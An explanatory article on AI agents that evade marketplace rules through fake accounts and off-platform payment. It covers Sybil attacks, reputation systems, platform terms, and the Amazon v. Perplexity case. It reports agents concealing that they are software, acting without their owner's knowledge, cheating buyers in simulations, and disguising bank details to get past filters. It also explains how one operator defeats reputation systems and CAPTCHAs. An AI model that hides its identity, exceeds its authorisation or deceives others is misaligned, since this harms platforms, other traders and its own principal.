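# AI agents that evade marketplace rules through fake identities and off-platform deals

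## Marketplaces, their rules, and the agents that trade on them

An online marketplace is a website or app where people and firms who do not know each other trade. The company that runs it is usually not a party to the trade. eBay and Facebook Marketplace are marketplaces for goods, and Upwork is one for freelance work. Anyone who opens an account accepts the platform's terms of service, a contract that sets out, among other things, who may hold an account and how users must pay. Marketplaces forbid users from holding several accounts under false identities, and most also forbid users who met on the platform from paying each other elsewhere.

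People have long evaded both rules. More recently, some marketplace users have been AI agents, systems that search, message, bid and pay on behalf of a person or firm, called the agent's principal. Whether agents break the rules, and who gains if they do, depends a good deal on what the rules protect, which in turn depends on what the marketplace sells.

### What the fee pays for

Suppose a small shop posts a job on a freelance platform, offering $1,000 to have its website's checkout page rebuilt. The platform's take rate, the share of the price it keeps as its fee, is 10%, so the platform keeps $100 and the freelancer receives $900. (The 10% is illustrative. Rates vary, and some platforms charge both sides.) The shop and the freelancer each use an AI agent. The shop's agent writes the posting, compares bids, negotiates, and may commit up to $1,000. The freelancer's agent looks for suitable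 postings, bids on them and agrees terms. Neither agent has to ask its principal before closing a deal.

For its $100, the platform first brings the buyer and seller together. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius et al., 2025) describes firms such as Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable as intermediaries that match millions of consumers with businesses, partly by standardising how the two sides deal with each other. Amazon requires sellers to follow its formats and policies and shoppers to use its interface, and it charges referral fees for access. Agents could erode this part of the business, since two agents that can communicate freely don't need a standard format. But the paper acknowledges that intermediaries often also help people find a suitable trading partner, vouch for quality, and put things right when a deal goes wrong.

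Platforms vouch for traders mostly through reputation systems, which are ratings, reviews or records that help users decide whom to trust. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a simulation of online trade between agents, uses a very simple one. After each sale, the buyer gives the seller +1 if the goods were at least as good as advertised and −1 if they were not, and later buyers use the total as a rough signal of quality.

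Escrow covers the cases that reputation misses. On a freelance platform, the client usually pays at the start and the platform holds the money until the work arrives. In the simulation, a seller who wants to back a claim about quality must instead post a deposit E, which is larger for a claim of high quality than for a claim of low quality. A buyer who doubts the claim can challenge it for a fixed cost C. If the claim was false, the seller forfeits the deposit and the buyer receives E − C. With a deposit of $200 and a challenge cost of $20, a cheated buyer would collect $180. Both arrangements need somebody to decide whether the work or goods were as promised, so escrow and dispute handling tend to come together.

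The platform finds the freelancer, displays her record and carries the messages, but it collects its fee only when the client pays her.

### Two rules and two evasions

A rating is useful only if it stays with the operator who earned it, meaning the person or firm that actually controls the account, whatever name the account carries. A freelancer who botches three jobs has a score of −3 under the simple system above. If she can open a second account for free, she starts again at 0. Dropping a bad record like this is called whitewashing. When it is free, nobody has to keep a record worse than a blank one, so bad ratings and bans do little to deter anyone.

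One operator can also pose as many independent participants to gain influence or escape limits, which is known in computer security as a Sybil attack. Our freelancer might submit five of the eight bids on the checkout job under five names, so that the shop's agent mistakes her price for the going rate. She might also use one of her accounts to hire another for a token job and leave it a glowing review. The rule of one account per person or firm is meant to prevent this.

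The rule against multiple accounts is meant to stop false identities, so it has legitimate exceptions, which make it harder to enforce. A design agency may need an account for each of its twelve employees, and two sisters may both freelance from the same laptop. If the platform mistakes the sisters for one operator and closes both accounts, it has produced two false positives (honest accounts flagged as breaking the rules), and each sister loses her income and the record she spent years building.

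The rule on payment exists because of the platform's $100 fee. If the shop pays the freelancer directly, any price between $900 and $1,000 leaves both with more cash than they would have had on the platform. At $950, each has $50 more, and the platform that introduced them gets nothing. This is an off-platform deal, a transaction between parties who met on a platform but settle outside it. Economists call it disintermediation, or leakage. The two also give up the escrow, the dispute handling and the review, so whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much they trust each other.

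That trade-off may shift as agents acquire payment systems of their own. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in trade by AI agents, describes several. Under one of them, the Agent Commerce Protocol, two agents sign an agreement, and the protocol holds the payment and deliverables in escrow while a separate agent judges whether the work meets the terms. The protocol then releases or returns the money. The shop and the freelancer could in principle buy escrow there instead of from the marketplace, but the protocol runs only on the platform of Virtuals, the company behind it. More than $3 million of trade between agents on that platform had no escrow or verification, according to an unaudited count by a related standard's drafters.

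An off-platform deal counts as evasion only where the marketplace's terms forbid it. On classified-ad sites, for example, people commonly meet in a car park and pay in cash, and the sites' operators expect them to.

Fake identities and off-platform deals overlap with account theft and ordinary scams, but they differ in who consents and who is harmed. A thief takes over an account without its owner's consent, and the owner is the first victim. An operator with five accounts has opened them, or perhaps rented them from willing owners, and the victims are the platform and everyone who relied on the accounts belonging to five different people. In a scam, one trader cheats the other. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in a simulated second-hand market, cites an eBay seller who mailed empty packages and Facebook Marketplace buyers who took goods after showing fake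 payment confirmations. In an off-platform deal, both traders agree and only the platform loses money.

Scammers also have reason to move a conversation off the platform, where the victim has no escrow and nobody to complain to. The same opening message can lead to a scam or a genuine off-platform deal. BazaarBench puts requests to pay or talk elsewhere in the same category as leaks of phone numbers, addresses and unprotected photos, so the total for that category is not a count of off-platform deals.

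### What agents can do in late 2026

Mao and colleagues sort agents by how much they may do alone. At level 0, an agent only gives advice. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and a person approves exceptions. At level 2, it acts independently within a policy, and a person reviews its work from time to time. At level 3, people set the goals and constraints but do not check individual transactions. At higher levels, a person is less likely to read the messages in which an agent moves a deal off the platform.

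Shopping agents mostly work under level 1 limits. The best known is probably Muse, which Meta launched in the United States and Canada in September 2026. Users had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late October, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). The tools in the title are Agent Profiles, which Walmart announced on 21 October. A customer registers each assistant as a separate profile in her account, then either approves every order or sets a spending cap, such as $50, $100 or $200. The agent never sees her card details, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Walmart compares the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. It suits the one-account rule well, because the agent has its own name and Walmart still knows whose agent it is.

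Amazon, by contrast, keeps outside agents out and offers its own. Its agent can fill a cart, buy essentials and track prices, and it reached Canada in November, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026). In September, Amazon blocked Muse and told users that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. The dispute is partly about who gets paid. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales that come through agents. If that fee comes on top of the platform's, a buyer and seller can save more by dealing directly.

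AI agents already sell goods on live marketplaces, with mixed results. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had an agent called Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had agreed a price, given a buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse told him from Robb's account that Robb was there. Robb knew nothing about it. Muse does not seem to have broken any marketplace rule, but an agent that can arrange a sale this way can also propose a way of paying, including one outside the platform.

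Upwork has also placed its freelance marketplace inside leading AI tools, so clients can reach it without leaving the assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026). On other sites, agents themselves take the jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists several that appeared in early 2026, including ClawGig, Clawlancer and WORQ. They copy the listings, bids, profiles and ratings of human gig platforms, and some add escrow. But new agents can join easily, the sites verify little, and ratings are sparse. An operator can also replicate an agent and run the copies around the clock. These conditions would make it hard to enforce a rule of one account per operator.

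The closest real case to the checkout job, with agents on both sides of a deal, is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and let its Claude models trade the employees' belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee, and after that nobody could intervene or approve a deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic said it did not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

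Anthropic's market was a friendly one among colleagues and charged no fee, so it cannot show whether agents would dodge one. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their worse deals, so principals may well also fail to notice when their agents break marketplace rules.

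### Three origins of an evasion

The shop's agent might write to the freelancer's agent and suggest that they settle directly and share the $100. The remedy depends on who is behind the message, but the message looks the same in every case.

The shop's owner may have ordered the off-platform deal by telling her agent to find a good freelancer on the platform and then pay outside it. In that case, the agent is her tool, and the obvious remedy is to penalize her or close her account. The agent's vendor can help by training it to refuse such instructions.

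Or the owner asked only for a working checkout page at the lowest possible cost. That goal is permitted, but the agent paid outside the platform to achieve it. Punishing an owner who didn't know about this might make her choose her next agent more carefully, but it doesn't fix the agent's behavior. Better training might, as might clearer instructions or tools that let the agent pay only through the platform.

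The remaining possibility is that the vendor built the evasion into the product, in which case every customer's agent behaves this way and penalties on single accounts are almost useless. The closest public example is Amazon's lawsuit against the startup Perplexity, filed in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, made purchases on Amazon covertly. This doesn't quite match either fake identities or off-platform deals, because the shopper behind Comet is a real customer who pays Amazon. Comet allegedly hid that an agent was doing the shopping, and that kind of concealment is a design decision. Rothschild and colleagues had warned that agents that imitate a person at a screen risk antagonizing businesses. A marketplace can sue the vendor, block its agents, or agree with the vendor on how they must identify themselves. PYMNTS reports that Home Depot has chosen to seek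 agreement. It allows agents on its site if they declare what they are and whose orders they carry out, and it is discussing with Meta how Muse could meet that condition.

Experimenters can separate the first two origins because they write the instructions. Wang and colleagues ran simulated markets of 100 agents for 30 days, saved them, and then let 20 of the agents in each continue for another week under three sets of orders. With ordinary instructions, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer without being told to. Sales targets and deadlines made every model do it more often. With orders to exploit other traders, 33.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through despite missing goods or an overstated condition, up from 15.4%. These are offences against other traders, not evasions of the platform's rules, so the figures do not measure how common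 evasion is. They do suggest that a principal's orders strongly affect how often agents misbehave, and that some misconduct remains without those orders.

A real platform can see the messages an agent sends but not the instructions it was given. The origin of an agent's behaviour can be hard to establish even in a well-publicised case. Days after Robb told his story, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was still investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorisation Robb had already given.

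## How platform rules reach an agent and when they bind it

The owner of the small shop accepted the freelance platform's terms when she opened her account, quite possibly before she had an agent. The platform's ban on outside payment can change what her agent does only if it reaches the agent through one of four routes, none of them fully reliable. The agent might read the terms, or the owner might pass the rule on. If neither happens, the developer may have trained the agent to respect such rules, or the platform's software may stop it from breaking them.

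### From a clause to an agent's behaviour

An agent built on a language model works from its developer's standing instructions, its owner's request, and the pages it has opened so far. To post the checkout job, it opens the posting form, which has a link to the terms of service at the foot of the page. The task gives the agent no reason to follow that link.

Some sites also publish rules for software in robots.txt, a file that search engines' crawlers check before they collect pages. eBay added a "Robot & Agent Policy" to its file in December 2025, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). But nothing forces a program to fetch the file, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser may never open it. The file also lists crawlers by name, with what each may visit. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains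 that Amazon had no name to list when it wanted to block Meta's Muse in September 2026, so it relied on its conditions of use instead.

An agent that reads the terms may still have to guess what they mean, since even people who make their living on Amazon have been unsure. Early in 2026, News_Amazon, the account that posts Amazon's announcements on its seller forum, told sellers about new requirements for automated software. One seller asked whether the rules covered the program that fetched his orders and sent back tracking numbers, and another asked about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. A third pointed out that the link to the policy led to the wrong page.

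The owner could fix much of this by telling her agent to pay only through the platform. Few owners will think of it, because they are thinking about the job and the price, and an instruction to spend as little as possible encourages the agent to pay off-platform. An owner who knows the rule may also want to break it.

Developers can influence how a model is used through a usage policy, a contract that sets out what customers may do with it, and through training, which shapes the model's behaviour whatever the customer wants. Both work best on conduct that is wrong everywhere. Southern (2026) reports in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* that Anthropic's October 2026 policy update names the planting of misleading content in sources that search engines and AI assistants draw on. Fake marketplace identities would fit easily into a list like that, but outside payment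 would not, since it is lawful and usually breaks no rule. A model that refused all direct payments could not, for example, pay a plumber. At most, developers can reasonably train a model to check the terms before moving a deal elsewhere, and to ask its owner when the terms are unclear.

Technical barriers don't depend on anyone's good intentions, but they can block agents they should allow and allow agents they should block. A browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software, with every page request. A site can use this string to block a particular agent only if the string identifies that agent. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release of its Comet browser that its AI products would not be authorised in the store, and Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

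In October 2026, software engineer Alex Wennerberg was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct when more than 20 listings appeared on his eBay account so quickly that eBay suspected a break-in. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reports that eBay removed the listings, reset his password and advised him to consider running antivirus software. Nobody had hacked him, but eBay's terms forbid automated tools that it has not approved, so eBay may have stopped a real breach of its rules while mistaking it for a hack.

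### What eBay, Amazon and Upwork require

eBay's user agreement already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access without its permission. The version in force since 20 February 2026 adds examples: buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* sets the old and new wording side by side, and the change looks more like a clarification than a new ban. The examples are mostly about buying, but the clause covers access "for any purpose", so it catches selling agents like Wennerberg's as well. It is also a ban with exceptions. CX Network reports that eBay's instructions for its shopping-cart pages block every automated agent except Google's shopping bot.

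eBay is more relaxed about accounts. It has long let members hold several, provided they don't use them to bid on their own items or get round a restriction. It is strict about payment: members may not offer to complete an eBay sale elsewhere, and eBay may charge a seller who does so its fee anyway.

Amazon has separate contracts for shoppers and sellers. Shoppers accept the *Conditions of Use*, whose licence excludes the use of robots and similar data-gathering tools, and any use of account information for the benefit of a third party. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a newer clause specifically about agents requires them to identify themselves in their user-agent string and to answer truthfully when asked on a page whether they are human. It also forbids them to imitate human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to screen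 out software). ConductAtlas tracks the terms of 352 platforms and marks this clause as unique among them.

Sellers have had similar duties since 4 March 2026. Their agents must identify themselves, follow Amazon's Agent Policy and stop when Amazon asks, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*. Despite that title, the contract allows agents that meet these conditions. For years, Amazon's code of conduct has limited sellers to one account per region unless they have a legitimate business need for more, and has forbidden them to divert Amazon's customers to other websites.

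Upwork's user agreement, as it stood in 2025, allowed one account per person. A client and freelancer who met on the site had to keep their payments on it for two years unless they paid a conversion fee. The shop's agent in the checkout job could therefore propose leaving the platform without proposing to break any rule, as long as somebody paid the fee. Upwork also barred automated access without permission, and barred freelancers from using generative AI in proposals or work where the client had restricted it. Given its later move into AI assistants, Upwork evidently welcomes agents when it controls how they access the platform.

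### Who is bound, and who answers for the agent

A contract generally binds people who agreed to it. For online terms, American courts ask whether the user had reasonably conspicuous notice of them and then did something that clearly signalled agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A shop owner who opened her own account and ticked the box accepting the terms easily meets this test.

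Suppose instead that her agent opened the account and ticked the box, and she never saw the page. Blaming the agent would be a weak defence. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, goes further by allowing software to form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did.

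An older case, *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), deals with software that collects data without reading the terms. Verio's program queried a database of website owners every day, and Register.com's terms appeared only alongside the results. A federal appeals court still held Verio to the terms because the company knew them and kept collecting the data. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon and got a popup about the conditions of use are in much the same position as Verio.

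Agency law determines who is legally responsible when one person acts for another. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American statement of this law, a principal agrees that an agent will act on her behalf and under her control, with power to change her legal position towards third parties. If a shop's human assistant arranged a forbidden side payment with a freelancer, the shop would be responsible for the deal if it had authorised him or if the freelancer reasonably believed it had. The law would usually also treat the shop as knowing what the assistant knew.

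Software does not fit well into agency law. The 2006 commentary to the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody foresaw. On that view, the shop's AI agent is a tool like a fax machine, not a legal agent. The owner is responsible for what it does and cannot share the blame with it as they might with a human assistant.

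Breach of contract generally doesn't require bad intent, so the platform's contractual rights are much the same whether the agent's owner ordered the off-platform deal or only asked for the lowest price. The same applies to firms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong fare information that its customer-service chatbot had given a passenger.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that agency law works better as a list of harms to prevent than as a set of rules to impose on software. The law disciplines human agents with incentives and penalties, which don't directly affect a program. Desai and Riedl prefer to limit what an agent can do through APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one program may make to another. For example, a payment API could allow an agent to send money only into the platform's escrow, though two agents could still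 exchange bank details in a chat and leave the transfer to their owners.

Desai and Riedl also find that developers' training lacks a counterpart to the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals, and they recommend adding one. More loyalty could lead agents to break the marketplace rules discussed here more often, because an agent devoted only to the shop would want to save it a share of the $100 fee. Developers would need to train agents to be loyal without deceiving other people.

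Platform terms are hard to enforce against a vendor that builds the evasion into its product, because its customers accepted the terms and the vendor itself may never have agreed to anything. Amazon therefore tried another branch of law against Perplexity.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California statute. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the CFAA claim required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's servers without authorisation, or beyond what it was allowed, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

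Comet is a browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an AI assistant. If a user asks the assistant to find a stroller on Amazon, the browser requests the page from Amazon, as any browser would. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The assistant then carries out the instruction in the user's browser. By this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

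Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter before it sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025. It treated Comet's alleged concealment as computer fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers took part by directing the assistant's actions inside password-protected parts of the store. Perplexity answered that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It had also said that users' login details stayed on their machines, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

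In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in San Francisco, called the question close but sided with Amazon, and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of the store while the case continued. Search Engine Journal explained that she treated the customer's consent and the platform's as separate requirements, so a shopper who gave Comet her password did not also give it Amazon's permission. The Ninth Circuit had set a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), when it held a company liable for entering Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity appealed, and the order never took effect because courts stayed it, according to an alert for retailers by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). Civil-liberties groups and the browser maker Mozilla urged the appeals court to reverse the order in ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae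 American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The panel found that Perplexity does not itself communicate with Amazon's servers. It also found that Perplexity does not gain access by using the assistant as its tool, because the user is the one who gains access, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA is about access by persons. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that, however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person". The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. The panel worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who use agents.

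The judges ruled narrowly, saying that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents and leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The reasoning depends heavily on how Comet works, so it may not protect agents with other designs. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise vendors to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit, which is hard to do when the agent runs in the cloud.

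Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents in their systems, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers' behavior contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter because the August ruling would lose its basis if Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's.

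There is no injunction against Comet. The August ruling on what "access" means binds federal courts across the western states. When Amazon filed its new complaint, no court had decided whether Perplexity had broken a contract or committed a tort. One possible claim is tortious interference, which means knowingly causing someone else to break a contract. It would fit Amazon's grievance better than the hacking claim did, because Comet allegedly leads shoppers to break their contracts with Amazon.

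The ruling moves legal risk from vendors to users. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's users stand if Perplexity isn't liable, and worries that people could face serious liability for not checking whether each site permits their software. Amazon has little reason to sue customers over a stroller when it can more easily block the agent or close the account. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* reports that Amazon's conditions have sent nearly all such disputes to private arbitration since 14 August 2026, so public rulings on how the agent clause binds shoppers may be slow to come.

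### Whether every rule deserves obedience

Platforms have a decent case for their rules against off-platform payment, apart from whether those rules legally bind an agent's owner. The main argument is that clients who pay elsewhere free-ride on the platform, which bears the cost of matching them either way. If most clients did this, the platform would have to charge for something else, perhaps for posting a job or submitting a bid, and people who never find a match would pay some of those fees.

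Platforms also cite safety and fraud. In a statement quoted by CX Network, eBay says its limits on agents keep interactions predictable and let it protect buyers and sellers. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. Constantin reports that Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Some of Amazon's other objections have more to do with revenue. It dislikes that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages, and Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

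Courts and legislators have already banned some rules that platforms defended in similar terms. Apple used to take up to 30% of purchases made in iPhone apps and forbade app makers to tell users, inside the app, about cheaper ways to pay. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2021), a federal judge in California found that this "anti-steering" rule broke the state's unfair-competition law. Apple then allowed links to outside payment but charged up to 27% on the resulting sales. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging anything on those sales. That December, the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but left room for some fee. A platform may therefore lose the power to stop sellers from mentioning other ways to pay, yet still be owed something for bringing in the customer.

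The European Union has written the point into law. Article 5 of its Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", a few very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Gatekeepers must let businesses promote offers, free of charge, to customers acquired through the platform, and make contracts with those customers elsewhere. They may not use parity clauses, which stop a business from offering a lower price on its own website or a rival's. The Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for breaking the first of these rules. Amazon's marketplace is covered, so a European seller who met a customer there may openly offer to sell to her directly next time. Upwork is far too small to qualify, so the Act does not affect its two-year rule.

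Parity clauses also offer a rough test of the free-riding argument. Booking.com said it needed them because travellers would otherwise find a hotel on its site and book more cheaply on the hotel's own. It dropped them in Germany in 2016 under pressure from the competition authority, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice noted in 2021 that the company's position there had since grown stronger. This is good evidence against one broad restriction in one industry, but weaker evidence about freelance work, where a client may hire the same person for years and the platform can lose years of fees after a single introduction.

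False names also have legitimate uses. A seller may use one to hide from a violent former partner. In a field experiment on Airbnb, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with white-sounding ones, which gives some people good reason to want a neutral name on their profile. But these people only need a pseudonym with other users. They don't need to deceive the platform about who they are or open a second account. Ratings stay as informative as before when one person keeps one record under an invented name, whereas whitewashing and Sybil attacks make them less informative. This hurts other users, who had no say in the platform's rules, however unfair those rules may be.

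An agent can save the same $100 through outside payment in very different ways. The shop's agent might find the freelancer through her own website and hire her there, which breaks no rule. It might find her on Upwork and tell its owner that hiring her off the platform requires a conversion fee. Or it might disguise bank details in a message to get past the platform's filters and mark the job as cancelled. In the last case, the platform has no chance to object, and the agent has involved its owner in a deception the owner may know nothing about.

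In *Epic v. Apple*, Epic both challenged Apple's rules in court and secretly evaded one. In August 2020 it added its own payment system to the game Fortnite through a change it had concealed from Apple's reviewers. The judge struck down Apple's steering ban but also held that Epic had broken its contract, and ordered it to pay Apple 30% of the more than $12 million it had collected through that system.

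Comet is a harder case because Amazon would have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself. Perplexity would then have needed a law that obliges shops to admit other companies' agents, and American law offers little of that kind. Perplexity's winning argument, that the user is the one who visits Amazon, would have been just as sound if Comet had identified itself, but Comet would probably still have been shut out. As long as identifying an agent mainly makes it easier to exclude, vendors will be tempted not to do it. Technical standards for agent identity won't remove that temptation by themselves. Statutes like the BOTS Act, which forbids getting around ticket sellers' purchase limits, won't remove it either, because they punish evasion without giving honest agents any right of entry.

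## What one operator gains from many identities

With several accounts, the freelancer bidding on the checkout job could praise her own work, take more than one person's share of anything the platform rations, escape a bad record, or manipulate an auction price. This used to take a lot of a person's time, but an agent can write the listings, answer the messages and do the small jobs that keep a spare account active.

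### Telling strangers apart

The basic result comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another with no company in charge. Giving the same task to several members protects the network against faulty ones, but not if one person controls all of them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one operator can always pose as several, except under conditions he considered unrealistic in any large network.

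John Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" makes assumptions that favour the defenders. Every message reaches every member within a limited time, nobody can jam the network, and members can sign their messages cryptographically, so nobody can steal another member's identity. A signature proves that today's message comes from the same identity as yesterday's, but because members know each other only through messages, they can't tell whether two identities have different owners.

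A member could test newcomers herself, but the only useful test is a task that one computer can't do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of random data. The task also has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. An operator with ρ times that member's resources can therefore pass as ρ members (rounded down), so a machine 50 times as powerful as the weakest one yields 50 identities. The member also has to test all the newcomers at the same time. Otherwise, the operator can reuse the same machine for each test and present any number of identities.

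She could also rely on other members, accepting any identity vouched for by q identities she has already accepted. But then q dishonest members, or a single operator with the resources to pass as q, can vouch for as many fakes as they like. Even a weak operator can get several identities accepted if honest members run their tests at different times, because he can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that gives him 100 identities.

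To prevent one operator from using many identities, members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test every newcomer at the same moment, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members in the network.

eBay and Upwork are central authorities, so Douceur's theorem doesn't condemn them to fake accounts. But a platform can vouch only for what it has checked, and Douceur warns that many systems depend on somebody else's checks without noticing. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which had nothing to do with file storage, would have undermined it. A marketplace that opens an account for anyone with an email address relies on email providers in the same way, and they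 hand out as many addresses as people ask for.

A stricter authority costs more to run. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets exactly one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check manually or in person, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Many websites have settled for cheaper checks. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* mentions schemes that make each new user use some computing power or pass a CAPTCHA. These are resource tests of Douceur's kind, and the resource a CAPTCHA tests is human attention. Attention was a good choice because one person has about as much of it as another, which keeps ρ close to 1. If an operator's agents can do the work that needed human attention, ρ is much higher, and the test limits honest users more than it limits the operator.

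Requiring physical presence works better. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists "pseudonym parties" among the proposed defences. Everyone who wants an identity must attend one of these gatherings at the same time, so nobody can attend two. They come close to meeting Douceur's conditions, but few people would attend one just to sell a single item, such as a keyboard.

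### Praise from one's own accounts

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to cheat a reputation system. In some networks, a member's score is the hours of work they have done for others minus the hours they have received. An operator who adds ten accounts, each falsely reporting five hours of work from him, raises his score by 50 without doing any work.

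Marketplaces make fake reviews harder to produce if they accept reviews only from paying customers. Suppose our freelancer's second account hires her first account for a token $20 job. The platform takes a 10% fee of $2 and the other $18 comes back to her, so fifty glowing reviews cost her $100. An honest beginner would need months to build the same record. A marketplace that charges no fee lacks even this small deterrent.

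Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, worked out which formulas can discount such praise. They treat a market as a graph, with accounts as points and ratings as links between them, and a reputation function as any rule that turns the graph into scores. A function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of the links, not on how the accounts are labelled. They proved that no symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks. Symmetric functions include average star ratings and PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them.

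In an extreme case, an operator copies an entire market. If the market has 1,000 accounts, the operator opens 1,000 more and has them rate one another in exactly the pattern of the originals. A symmetric function can't distinguish the copy from the original, so if the best original account belongs to a freelancer with hundreds of happy clients, that freelancer's fake twin gets the same score. The operator doesn't always need to copy the whole market. According to Loiseau's lecture slides in *Network Economics* (2016), the impossibility holds even when an operator may add only one extra account.

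Some asymmetric functions do better because they measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer who is asking. Max-flow, for example, treats each past payment or rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust it carries, and scores a seller by how much could flow from the buyer to her. Suppose the shop once paid a designer $300, and the designer once paid our freelancer $200. Her score for the shop is 200, because the narrowest pipe between them is 200 wide. Inventing million-dollar payments among fifty accounts of her own won't raise it, because everything still has to pass through the designer's pipe, which she can't widen. *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agent marketplaces, builds on the same idea and caps a seller's score at what the buyer has paid to providers it already knows.

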